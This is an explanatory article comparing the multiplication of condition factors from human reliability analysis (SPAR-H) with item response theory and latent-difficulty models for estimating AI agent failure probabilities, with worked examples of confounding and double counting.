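# Item response theory and latent-difficulty models as alternatives to multiplying condition factors in AI risk analysis

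## What are condition factors, and what is item response theory?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing. These models explain right and wrong answers in terms of the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, neither of which can be observed directly. Researchers now fit the same equations to AI models' results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

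Multiplying condition factors is a simpler way than item response theory to estimate the probability that an AI model will fail at a job. The analyst takes a failure rate for ordinary conditions and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes the job harder. This method comes from human reliability analysis, the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people make mistakes in places such as nuclear control rooms. Both methods can produce a probability of failure, but they need different data and combine influences on different scales, so two analysts who start from the same facts can get quite different numbers.

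### Multiplying a base failure probability

The multiplied estimate starts with a base failure probability, which is the chance of failure under nominal conditions, when nothing in particular is wrong. For each given condition that holds, the analyst multiplies this probability by a number called a condition factor. Human reliability analysts call the condition itself a performance-shaping factor.

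SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a simple example of the method. Its developers released the first version in 1995 for a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) programme, and *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, 2005) sets out the version described here. The analyst first decides whether the person's task is diagnosis or action. Diagnosis means working out what is going on and what to do about it, and has a base failure probability of 0.01. Action means carrying out a step, such as operating a valve, and has a base failure probability of 0.001.

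The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors. The table gives the condition factors for the 2005 version, as listed in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007). A nominal rating always has a factor of 1. Where a slash separates two numbers, the first is for diagnosis and the second is for action.

| Performance-shaping factor | Adverse levels | Favourable levels |
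|---|---|---|
| Available time | barely adequate 10; inadequate: failure certain | extra 0.1; expansive as low as 0.01 |
| Stress | high 2; extreme 5 | none |
| Complexity | moderate 2; high 5 | obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | low 10 / 3 | high 0.5 |
| Procedures | poor 5; incomplete 20; not available 50 | symptom-oriented 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
| Ergonomics and interface | poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | good 0.5 |
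| Fitness for duty | degraded 5; unfit: failure certain | none |
| Work processes | poor 2 / 5 | good 0.8 / 0.5 |

For a diagnosis under high stress, of moderate complexity, with poor written procedures, the estimated probability of failure is 0.01 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 0.2, or one in five. For an action with the same ratings, it is 0.02. Step-by-step guidance from the NRC adds an adjustment for dependence between errors and a check against a minimum value, but the product largely determines the final estimate.

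The numbers in the table have mixed origins. Boring and Blackman trace the 0.01 to THERP, an older and more laborious method, whose tables give it as the median chance that a control-room crew fails to diagnose an abnormal event within 30 minutes. The 0.001 matches entries for errors such as activating a switch by mistake when the decision behind the action was sound. The stress factors also come from THERP. Other factors have less evidence behind them. The developers had no error data for poor teamwork in a crew, so in 1995 they likened it to poor training and gave it a factor of 10. Later versions fold it into "work processes" and cut the factor to 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action. The factor for missing procedures rose from 10 to 50. Most of the factors below 1, which credit good conditions, rest on expert judgement.

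Boring and Blackman repeat a caution from the method's documentation that the underlying data may not combine by multiplication and that the factors may not act independently. For instance, short time and high stress often occur together, so one cause can raise the estimate twice. Even within human reliability analysis, not every method simply multiplies the factors. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the NRC, combines some influences by a probabilistic sum (the chance that at least one of several independent causes produces a failure) and others by linear addition.

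On paper the form carries over to an AI agent with little effort. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Suppose it fails on 2% of routine tasks. Give a factor of 3 to long context (a large amount of text that bears on the task at once), 2 to ambiguous instructions and 2.5 to unfamiliar tools. When all three conditions hold, the estimate is

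P(failure) = 0.02 × 3 × 2 × 2.5 = 0.30

These inputs are all invented for illustration, and the procedure is a proposal, not established practice. The published precedents do not give numbers like these. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, proposed bringing human reliability analysis into the engineering of AI systems, as part of a framework and a research agenda. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, looked for a counterpart to each performance-shaping factor in a self-driving car under remote supervision. An operator's attention corresponds to the way the driving system allocates its resources, and fatigue corresponds to degraded sensors or a shortage of computing capacity. For experience they proposed a new factor, "system maturity", which covers the data behind the system,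 its test results and the range of driving conditions it is certified for. This vocabulary is sensible but does not include multipliers, and there seems to be no counterpart to the SPAR-H table with measured factors for long context, ambiguity or unfamiliar tools.

Multiplying condition factors can also give an estimate above 1, which is not a probability. If the agent's base failure probability were 8% instead of 2%, the same three factors would give an estimate of 1.2. An analyst can cap the product at 1 or correct it in some other way. Item response theory avoids the problem by adding effects on a different scale.

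### The response matrix and log-odds

Item response theory starts from a response matrix, a table with one row for each AI model and one column for each item, meaning a test question or task. Each cell holds a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, shows a real matrix for 50 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, on the same 100 items. The raw table looks like noise, but when its rows and columns are sorted by their totals, the 1s cluster toward one corner and thin out toward the opposite one. Strong models succeed on nearly every item, and weak models succeed only on the items that almost all the others also get right. Results would show this pattern if models and items all lay on a single scale, but a given set of results need not show it.

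A plain average doesn't account for how hard the items were. If one AI model scores 70% on an easy set of items and another scores 60% on a hard set, we can't tell from the percentages alone which model is stronger. To compare the models, we need to estimate the items' difficulty on a scale where it can be subtracted from ability.

That scale is log-odds. The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the probability of failure is 0.2, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the log-odds are ln(0.25) = -1.39. Converting back gives 1/(1 + exp(1.39)) = 0.2. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero. Swapping failure for success flips the sign, so a success probability of 0.8 has log-odds of +1.39.

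Every number on this scale converts to a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so no sum of effects can produce a probability of 1.2. Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but the change in probability depends on the starting value. A failure probability of 1% rises to 2.7%, one of 20% to 40%, and one of 80% to 92%. A fixed step in log-odds therefore acts almost like a fixed condition factor when failures are rare. The approximation gets worse as failures become more common, because the probability can't rise above 1.

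### The Rasch model

The simplest model in item response theory bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It has one number for each AI model and one for each item:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

The log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. An AI model with ability 2 therefore has an 88% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 2 and a 12% chance on an item of difficulty 4. The corresponding failure probabilities are 12%, 50% and 88%. A fitting procedure searches for the abilities and difficulties that best account for the whole response matrix.

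Ability and difficulty affect predictions only through their difference. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero of the scale is a convention, like zero degrees Celsius. "Ability" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a latent measure of performance within a specified benchmark domain and evaluation protocol, and warns against reading it as general intelligence.

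A second AI model with ability 3 would succeed on the easiest of the three items 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the model with ability 2. It would succeed 73% of the time against 50% on the middle item, and 27% against 12% on the hardest. The gap in percentage points varies, but the second model's odds of success are 2.72 times the first's on every item. This is because the Rasch model subtracts difficulty from ability, so an item's difficulty cancels out when two AI models are compared. Analysts can therefore compare AI models that took different items, provided that the items sit on a common scale and the Rasch model fits the results.

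Under the Rasch model, when AI models take the same items, the number each one gets right captures all the information in the data about its ability, so knowing which items it got right adds nothing. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that anyone who ranks AI models by average score should first test whether the Rasch model fits, since only then is the average a complete summary.

The basic formula has no term for conditions, so a condition such as long context or an unfamiliar tool counts only as part of an item's difficulty unless the analyst adds a separate term for it.

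### Discrimination, floors and ceilings

The Rasch model assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. Real items differ. Some separate strong AI models from weak ones sharply, while others depend on a good deal besides ability. The two-parameter model gives each item a second number, its discrimination, which multiplies the gap:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(-discrimination × (ability - difficulty)))

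Higher discrimination raises an AI model's success rate on items below its ability and lowers it on items above. At ability 2, a model succeeds on an item of difficulty 0 with probability 73% if the discrimination is 0.5, and 98% if it is 2. On an item of difficulty 4, the same model's success rate is 27% at the lower discrimination and 2% at the higher one.

When items differ in discrimination, which of two items is harder can depend on the ability of the AI model taking them. Suppose item A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and item B has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. A model with ability 0 has a 50% chance of success on A and 12% on B, so B is much harder for it. A model with ability 2 has a 73% chance on A and 88% on B, so A is harder for it. The number of right answers is also no longer enough to estimate ability, because a success on an item with high discrimination should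 count for more. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which applies the two-parameter model to language models, presents this as the main difference between an ability estimate and accuracy, which treats all items alike.

Guessing calls for a further change. On a four-option multiple-choice question, even a hopeless AI model should be right about a quarter of the time, whereas the formulas so far let its success rate sink to zero. The three-parameter model adds a floor:

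P(success) = floor + (1 - floor)/(1 + exp(-discrimination × (ability - difficulty)))

With a floor of 0.25 and a discrimination of 1, the AI model with ability 2 succeeds on the item of difficulty 4 about 34% of the time, compared with 12% without the floor. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 62.5%, so an item's difficulty is no longer the ability level at which the chance of success is 50%.

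The four-parameter model also caps the probability of success by replacing the 1 in "1 - floor" with an upper limit below 1. Educational testers rarely use it, but it deserves more attention from anyone concerned with failures, because the other models let the failure probability shrink toward zero as ability grows. At ability 10 and difficulty 0, the Rasch model gives a failure probability of about 0.005%. With a ceiling of 0.98 and no floor, the failure probability is 2%, and no further gain in ability will lower it. That is more than 400 times the Rasch figure, although the two curves barely differ in the middle of the scale. A mislabelled answer or a tool that occasionally crashes could produce such a ceiling.

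### Local independence

All four models assume local independence, which means that results are independent of one another once ability and difficulty are given. The results are usually still strongly related in the raw data.

Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry explained the difference in 1968 with a survey of 1,000 people about two journals. Of the 500 people who read journal A, 52% also read journal B, compared with 28% of the 500 who did not read A. This association disappears when the sample is split by education. Among the 500 people with high education, 60% of A's readers and 60% of its non-readers read B. Among the 500 with low education, both figures were 20%. People with high education were more likely to read each journal, which accounts for the whole association.

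In item response theory, ability plays the role of education. Suppose there are two items of difficulty 0 and a pool of AI models, half with ability 2 and half with ability -2. Under the Rasch model, the strong half fail each item 12% of the time and the weak half 88% of the time, so the overall failure rate on each item is 50%. If failures on the two items were independent, an AI model drawn at random would fail both 25% of the time. The actual figure is about 40%, because an AI model that fails the first item is more likely to be weak. Multiplying the failure rates is correct for an AI model of known ability. A strong one fails both items about 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12).

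The assumption fails when items share something that ability does not capture. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the examples of questions about the same reading passage and items that use the same prompt template. An AI model that misreads the passage will tend to miss all the questions about it, whatever the model's ability. Analysts can look for such links by checking whether the errors left after fitting the item response model correlate between pairs of items.

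Human test-takers remember questions they have seen, so testers get only one answer per person and item and have to infer the probability of a correct answer. They can check a predicted probability only against the success rate of a group of test-takers with similar ability. An AI model that keeps no memory between runs, and whose output has some randomness, can attempt the same item a hundred times. Its success rate estimates the probability directly, with a standard error of at most five percentage points, so researchers can check the prediction for a single model on a single item.

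### From exams to AI models

Rasch, the American psychometrician Frederic Lord and the sociologist Lazarsfeld developed the theory separately in the 1950s and 1960s. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* traces the two-parameter model to Lord in 1952 and Allan Birnbaum in 1968. The theory came into wide use in the late 1970s and 1980s, when personal computers made the fitting practical, and it now underlies large examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination. AI researchers use the same equations with language models as the respondents and benchmark questions as the items, a set-up that *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) credits to Vania and colleagues in 2021 and Lalor and colleagues in 2024. Jeon and colleagues extended the Rasch model in 2021 to handle cases where particular items favour particular respondents, and the same paper applies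 their extension to language models. Some newer work focuses more on the items than the models. For example, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) fits the Rasch model to the answers of many language models to grade the difficulty of each task. Other researchers apply the theory to tasks other than answering exam questions. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) treats language models as graders of short written answers, and cites recent work that uses the theory to check the reliability of AI judges and to predict which AI model should handle which query.

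## How does multiplying condition factors count one cause twice?

Multiplying condition factors gives the right answer if each factor measures only the effect of its own condition and that effect stays the same when other conditions are present. Suppose that, on every task, long context triples an AI agent's failure rate and ambiguous instructions double it. Having both then multiplies the failure rate by six, even if the two conditions nearly always occur together.

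Multiplying condition factors can inflate a risk estimate for three reasons, and fixing one leaves the others in place. Analysts may estimate a factor from data in which its condition tends to occur alongside another cause of failure. They may define two factors so that both describe the same thing. Or the factors may be sound, but the conditions may do less damage together than the product implies. This last case isn't strictly double counting, because there are two real causes, but it also inflates the estimate.

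### Factors estimated one at a time

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent fails on 2% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Long context occurs on 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy tasks. Ambiguous instructions occur at the same rates, and the two conditions are independent within each class. Neither condition affects the chance of failure, so an easy task with both still has a 2% chance of failure. The analyst can see the conditions and the failures, but not which tasks are hard.

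In 10,000 tasks, the expected results are:

| Conditions present | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3,200 | 200 | 104 | 3.1% |
| Exactly one | 1,600 | 1,600 | 352 | 11.0% |
| Both | 200 | 3,200 | 644 | 18.9% |

The analyst takes 3.1% as the base failure probability. Tasks with long context alone fail 11% of the time, so the condition factor for long context is 11/3.06, or about 3.6. Ambiguous instructions get the same factor by the same reasoning. For a task with both conditions, the estimate is

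P(failure) = 0.0306 × 3.596 × 3.596 = 0.396

The true figure is 18.9%, less than half that. No group of these tasks can have a true failure rate above 20%, because even the hard tasks fail no more often than that.

The conditions predict failure only because they are signs of a hard task. The share of tasks that are hard is 6% with neither condition present, 50% with one, and 94% with both. The factor of 3.6 measures how much more often the agent meets hard tasks when a condition is present, so multiplying by it twice counts the same difficulty twice. Statisticians call this confounding. More data wouldn't correct it, because the figures in the table are exact expectations with no sampling error.

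The analyst could instead ignore ambiguity and compare all long-context tasks with all the others. The failure rates are then 16.4% and 5.6%, a factor of 2.9. Using that factor for both conditions gives a predicted failure rate of 26%, which is still too high.

SPAR-H has a correction for large products, which analysts apply when three or more conditions are adverse. Su, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Dependent Performance Shaping Factors in SPAR-H*, give the formula:

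P(failure) = base × product / (base × (product - 1) + 1)

This amounts to multiplying the odds of failure, instead of the probability, by the product of the factors, so the resulting probability can never exceed 1. But it still gives 29% for the agent, so keeping the estimate within bounds doesn't remove the double counting.

### Correcting a factor for correlation

Human reliability analysts have tried to correct the factors themselves. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, worked on two of SPAR-H's factors, stress and complexity. They start from the premise that complex situations also tend to be stressful. If errors are five times as common in complex situations, some of that increase may be due to stress, in which case the factor for complexity alone should be smaller than 5.

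To split the increase, they look for a complexity factor x and a stress factor y whose product is the observed increase N:

x × y = N

They need a second equation to fix both numbers. For this they treat the two factors as normally distributed quantities with a correlation ρ and equal standard deviations, and set y to its expected value given x. Their published results correspond to a mean of 1 for both factors, which is the nominal value, so

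y = 1 + ρ(x - 1)

Substituting this into the first equation gives a quadratic:

ρx² + (1 - ρ)x - N = 0

With a correlation of 0.588 and N = 5, the solution is x = 2.59, which leaves 1.93 for stress. The same calculation reduces a factor of 2 to 1.53. If an analyst rates both conditions at their highest level, the product falls from 25 to 6.7. At a correlation of 1, each factor would be the square root of 5 and the product would be 5, so the shared cause would count once.

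The method assumes that the factors follow a normal distribution, but that would allow negative factors, which have no meaning, and SPAR-H's factors take only a few fixed values. It also assumes equal standard deviations, which nothing in the data supports. Finally, the correction is valid only if the original 5 came from records in which stress rose along with complexity. Takao and colleagues note that the origin of the data behind THERP, the basis of many SPAR-H factors, is unclear. If the 5 already described complexity with stress held constant, the correction would make a sound factor too small.

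The correction also can't represent a cause other than the two conditions. In the agent example, long context and ambiguity have a correlation of 0.36, and the formula cuts their factors from 3.6 to 2.4. The estimate for both conditions becomes 17.5%, close to the true 18.9%. But the estimate for one condition alone falls to 7.3%, while the uncorrected factor correctly gave 11%. Both factors also remain well above 1, although neither condition has any effect.

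The correlation of 0.588 between stress and complexity is inflated by events with no operator error. It comes from *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis* (Park, Jung and Kim, 2019), a study of reports on 222 unplanned shutdowns and safety-system activations at Korean nuclear plants. Operator errors played a part in 64 of them. For each event, Park, Jung and Kim recorded a 1 for every factor that contributed to an error and a 0 for the others, then correlated the results. Their published counts reproduce the coefficients only if the calculation includes all 222 events. The 158 events with no operator error have zeros for every factor, which raises the correlations. Among the 64 events with errors, the correlation between stress and complexity would be about 0.52, which hardly changes the correction, but the correlation between procedures and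 training would drop from 0.65 to about 0.12.

American data give weaker correlations for the same pair. Boring (2010), in *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?*, examined SPAR-H ratings for 651 subtasks in 82 incident reports. Stress and complexity correlated at 0.15 for diagnosis and 0.35 for action. With those values, the formula would cut the factor of 5 to 3.6 for diagnosis and 3.0 for action, instead of 2.59. Both datasets consist of incidents, so they can't show how often the conditions coincide in ordinary work.

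Su and colleagues correct for the same problem differently and get a much smaller change. They give each factor a weight that falls as its correlations with the other seven rise, and use the weight to pull the factor towards 1. In their worked case, a failure to restore a reactor's cooling, the estimated probability drops only from 0.05125 to 0.04726. Their weights depend on correlations across past events, so they pull a factor towards 1 even when every other condition in the case is nominal and nothing is counted twice. A correlation alone also can't show which of two conditions causes the other. *Analysis of Causal Relationships in Performance Shaping Factors* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines correlations with a structured form of expert judgement.

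### Two factors for the same thing

Some of the correlation between conditions in SPAR-H comes from the method's wording. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, interviewed consultants who used SPAR-H in the petroleum industry and read some of the resulting analyses. They found that the main SPAR-H guideline treats time pressure as a form of stress, while another puts perceived time pressure under available time. An operator with barely enough time for a diagnosis gets a factor of 10. If the analyst also rates the resulting pressure as high stress, the product is 20, or 50 for extreme stress, even though the operator's only problem is too little time.

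In Boring's data, ratings of available time and stress had a correlation of 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. Laumann and Rasmussen suggest that the factors' overlapping definitions could explain these high values. Short time may cause stress, or analysts may be recording the same fact under both factors, and the correlation alone can't show which.

Procedures have a similar problem. SPAR-H rates the quality of written procedures under "procedures" and the crew's use of them under "work processes". When a procedure doesn't exist, the crew can't use it, so an analyst might reasonably mark down both. For an action, the factors are 50 and 5, so the second rating alone raises the estimated failure probability from 0.05 to 0.25. Laumann and Rasmussen also point out that having no procedure and ignoring a procedure should have much the same effect, yet the factor for having none is ten times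 larger.

An AI risk analysis could easily make this mistake too, for instance by using one factor for long context and another for the number of documents the agent must read. Better data wouldn't fix it, because the problem is in the list of conditions.

Boring discusses William Galyean's suggestion to cut the list to three factors, for the individual, the organisation and the environment, which might be distinct enough to avoid overlap. A short list may be safer to multiply, but Boring objects that analysts also use the factors to find possible errors and prevent them, and a long list helps them do that. A designer who learns only that a new control room has a poor "environment" doesn't know what to change.

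### Effects that weaken in combination

Suppose an experimenter assigns conditions to the same tasks at random, so that task difficulty can't distort the comparison. The agent fails 2% of the time under nominal conditions, and 10% of the time with either long context or ambiguous instructions alone. Each factor is therefore 5, and multiplying them predicts a failure rate of 50% when both conditions hold. If the effects add instead, each condition contributes 8 percentage points and the joint rate is 18%. Testing each condition separately can't show which figure is right.

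Human reliability analysts chose multiplication without settling whether it was justified either. For an NRC review, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight of the nine developers and researchers of these methods whom they approached. Most described multiplication as a convention inherited from earlier methods. According to the interview notes on SPAR-H, "there is mathematically no clear justification" for it. Seven of the eight believed that the factors are interdependent, although their methods mostly treat them as independent.

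The review doesn't distinguish between two meanings of "interdependent". Conditions may tend to occur together, or one condition may change the effect of another. The review suggests that addition suits independent factors and multiplication may suit interdependent ones. But multiplication isn't justified when factors merely occur together, as in the agent example, where it fails badly. Most developers' belief that factors are interdependent is therefore a reason to test combinations, but not to multiply.

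The published tests favour addition but don't establish it. Baweja and colleagues cite studies of stresses such as heat and noise, and report that the combined effect was very rarely greater than the sum of the separate effects. The developer of HEART, a method with 38 error-producing conditions, said the same in an interview, and added that one stress sometimes offsets another, as when noise cancels some of the effect of lost sleep. But a developer of NARA, HEART's successor for nuclear plants, recalled data in which several factors together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Park and colleagues also cite a study in which error probabilities rose dramatically when procedures and experience were both poor. Many of the experiments tested only one or two conditions and weren't designed to find a general rule.

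Park and colleagues also compared a multiplied score with observed errors. Six crews of three licensed operators each worked through six emergencies in a control-room simulator. The product of the SPAR-H factors for experience, complexity and available time had a correlation of only 0.085 with the crews' error rates, too small to distinguish from zero with 36 runs. A weighted sum of two groups of factors had a correlation of 0.53. The comparison favors the weighted sum, because the researchers fitted its weights to the same 36 runs and included measurements such as workload that the product left out, but this doesn't explain the product's near-zero correlation.

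Adding effects doesn't guarantee a valid probability. IDHEAS-ECA adds most of its condition effects, but in a simulation by Baweja and colleagues, it produced probabilities above 1 in between about 1% and nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on the type of mental failure.

### Reasons to multiply anyway

The best argument for multiplication is that analysts can use it when they have almost no data. Eight conditions that are each present or absent make 256 combinations, and nobody will have tested most of them on a new system. Multiplication requires only a base failure probability and eight factors. The result is also easy to audit, because a reviewer can see which rating raised the estimate and dispute that rating without rerunning a statistical model. HEART's developer told Baweja and colleagues that he had considered expressing the effects as percentages, but people had difficulty understanding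 percentages.

Some developers also value the high estimates. The NARA developer said there is a preference for conservative numbers, and other developers saw a result above 1 as a sign that a situation needs attention, whatever the exact probability. This makes sense for screening, where analysts use rough estimates to decide which tasks deserve closer study. Overestimating creates some extra work but makes them less likely to miss a danger.

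The defence is weaker when someone uses the factors to choose a remedy. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the multiplied estimate implies that shortening the context would cut the failure rate on tasks with both conditions from 39.6% to 11%. The true rate is 18.9%, and it would not change, because the tasks would be just as hard. Double counting is also an unreliable safety margin. In this example, the estimate is exactly right when one condition is present and more than twice the true figure when both are. An analyst who wants to be cautious can add a margin openly and state its size.

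### Favourable conditions

Multiplication can also make a system look too safe, because factors below 1 can overlap. Suppose an unmistakable alarm makes a reactor fault obvious, which gives the operators time to spare. SPAR-H has a factor of 0.1 for an obvious diagnosis and another for extra time. An analyst who applies both to the starting failure probability of 0.01 gets 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000. If the alarm is the only real advantage and deserves a single factor of 0.1, the right answer is one in 1,000. The correction by Takao and colleagues moves every factor towards 1, so it raises a favourable factor of 0.1 to 0.19, nearly doubling the estimated failure probability.

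Factors estimated one at a time can produce the same error. Suppose the same agent now faces a set of tasks in which only one in 17 is hard, and that short context and clear instructions are favourable conditions, each present on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. The agent fails on 11% of tasks with neither advantage, 3.06% with one and 2.07% with both. The factor for each advantage is 3.06/11, or 0.278, and applying it twice to 11% gives 0.85%. That is less than half the failure rate on easy tasks, which is the lowest rate the agent can achieve. If half the tasks were hard, as before, the same procedure would err on the side of caution, estimating 6.4% when the true rate is 3.1%. An analyst who doesn't know how many tasks are hard therefore can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

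NARA's developers spent a couple of years trying to build favourable conditions into their method, but gave up because they found no consistent effect. They used the term "John Wayne effect" to mean that a hero might rescue the situation, but a risk assessment can't assume he will be on shift.

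## How are conditions built into a latent-difficulty model?

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of failure are difficulty minus ability. To include the conditions an AI agent works under, the analyst adds a term for each one:

log-odds of failure = difficulty - ability + sum of condition effects

A condition effect is the shift in log-odds that a condition causes when the task and the AI model stay the same. Difficulty now means difficulty under nominal conditions, where every condition effect is zero.

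Suppose an agent has ability 2, long context has a condition effect of 1, and ambiguous instructions have an effect of 0.5. These numbers are invented, like the others below that have no source. The formula gives these failure probabilities:

| Task difficulty | Nominal | Ambiguous | Long context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 62.2% |
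| 3 | 73.1% | 81.8% | 88.1% | 92.4% |

Long context has the same effect in every row, but it multiplies the failure rate by 2.5 on the easiest task and by only 1.2 on the hardest. An analyst who applied the hardest task's condition factor of 1.2 to the easiest task would predict a failure rate of 5.7%, less than half the true 11.9%.

If the formula has no terms for conditions, their effects end up in the other numbers. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which fits a Rasch model to AI agents' results, warns that a task's fitted difficulty may reflect how strictly the task is graded or how familiar it is to the AI models. An agent's fitted ability may likewise reflect the quality of its scaffold, the software that gives a language model its tools and turns its output into actions.

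### When a condition does more harm in some cases

In the simple sum, long context adds the same amount to the log-odds of failure on every task, for every AI model, and whatever other conditions are present. Analysts can relax this assumption with interaction terms.

A condition-by-item term lets a condition's effect vary between tasks. Long context may matter little when the agent needs only the latest message, but a lot when it must reconcile facts from twenty documents. If the average effect is 1 and the effect on the reconciliation task is 1.8, that task's interaction term is +0.8. A condition-by-model term lets the effect vary between AI models. A model trained on many long documents might have a term of -0.6, which reduces the effect from 1 to 0.4.

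A condition-by-condition term covers pairs of conditions that do more or less harm together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, the term is negative if a long context contains a sentence that clears up an ambiguous instruction, and positive if the context contains several passages that the instruction could refer to.

Whether two conditions interact depends on the scale used. In the earlier example, the agent's failure rate rose from 2% to 10% under either condition alone. With both conditions present, multiplication predicted a rate of 50% and addition predicted 18%. On the log-odds scale, each condition adds 1.69, so a model without an interaction term predicts 38%. If the true rate under both conditions is 18%, the interaction term is -1.01, and if it is 50%, the term is +0.50. Leaving the term out is therefore an empirical assumption about how the conditions combine,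 just as multiplying is.

With 20 AI models, 200 tasks and 8 conditions, the simple sum has 228 terms to estimate. Including a term for every pairing of a condition with a task, an AI model or another condition adds 1,788 more. Psychometricians have developed three families of models that keep the number of terms manageable.

### Fischer's linear logistic test model

In 1973 the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model, which replaces each item's difficulty with a weighted sum of the item's features. Winsteps' *LLTM*, a help page for the Rasch software Facets, explains it with arithmetic questions. The analyst counts how often each operation occurs in each question, and the fitting procedure estimates how much difficulty each operation contributes. If an addition contributes 0.4 and a multiplication 1.1, a question with two additions and one multiplication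 has difficulty 2 × 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.9.

For an agent, the features might be the number of tools a task needs and the length of its context. A condition is one more feature, set to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Five or ten numbers might be enough to model the difficulty of two hundred tasks, and the analyst can also predict the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted. According to Winsteps, the most successful use of the approach is the Lexile system, which predicts how hard English prose is to read. In AI, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts the difficulty of new coding tasks from their features. The state of the code repository, the tests and the reference solution all improve the prediction over using the written problem statement alone.

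The drawback is that two tasks with the same features must have exactly the same difficulty, which is rarely true of real work. Winsteps therefore recommends first estimating each item's difficulty freely, then using ordinary regression to see how much of it the features explain. The unexplained differences indicate how far to trust a prediction for a new task. Later psychometricians generalised Fischer's idea. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (von Davier, 2026) traces this line of work to explanatory item response theory, the general framework that De Boeck and Wilson published in 2004.

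### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre set out in 1989, keeps a separate difficulty for every item and adds a number for each level of any other influence on the result, called a facet. The classic facet is the examiner, since a strict examiner lowers everyone's marks.

Researchers now apply the model to AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings of written summaries on a five-point scale. The log-odds of one rating over the rating just below it are

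quality of the summary - severity of the rater - severity of the dimension - threshold

The dimension is the aspect being judged, and some aspects get lower marks than others. The threshold reflects how hard it is to move up from a given rating to the next. Pass-or-fail results have only one threshold, so the formula reduces to the sum of condition effects.

For an agent, an analyst using a many-facet model might divide context length into four levels and find effects of 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, which would mean that length adds little difficulty until the longest level. A linear logistic test model that uses a single number for the effect of each doubling of length would miss that jump and show a steady increase instead. But it could predict the effect of a length between two tested ones, which the many-facet model can't do because it only estimates effects for tested levels.

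The many-facet model is a case of Fischer's linear logistic test model if the analyst treats each pairing of a task and a condition as a separate item, with features such as "this is task 17" and "the context is long". The conversion also works in the other direction: Winsteps shows how to run Fischer's model in many-facet software by entering each feature as many times as it occurs in the item.

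According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model, rather than the model to fit the data. This is reasonable for an exam board, which can drop a question that doesn't fit. A risk analyst should be wary of it, because dropping the tasks on which long context did unusual harm would discard the most important results.

### Mixed models

Mixed models, also called hierarchical or multilevel models, keep all the interaction terms but constrain them by assuming that the terms of each kind follow a distribution, usually a normal one. The analyst estimates the spread of that distribution along with the individual terms, so the estimates for a task with few runs draw partly on data from other tasks.

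Suppose the effect of long context averages 0.5 across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On one task, a few runs give an estimate of 2, with a standard error of 1. The model weights that estimate by 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) = 0.2 and the average by 0.8, which gives an effect of 0.8. If many more runs gave the same estimate with a standard error of 0.25, the weights would swap and the effect would be 1.7.

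Statisticians call this partial pooling. It guards against mistaking a lucky or unlucky streak for a real effect, and over many tasks it reduces the average error. But it also pulls the estimate for a task that really is unusually dangerous toward the average until enough runs show that the task is different. An analyst who worries about exceptions should look at the estimated spread as well as the individual estimates.

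Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use a mixed model with scaffolds in the role of conditions. Their formula for a single benchmark is

log-odds of success = constant + task + model + scaffold + task-by-model + task-by-scaffold + model-by-scaffold

Every term except the constant is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Hardy and colleagues describe the model as a many-facet Rasch model with random items, so it belongs to two of the three families. A three-way term would capture an AI model doing badly on a particular task with a particular scaffold. The formula leaves it out because agents rarely attempt the same combination more than once, so such an effect can't be distinguished from chance.

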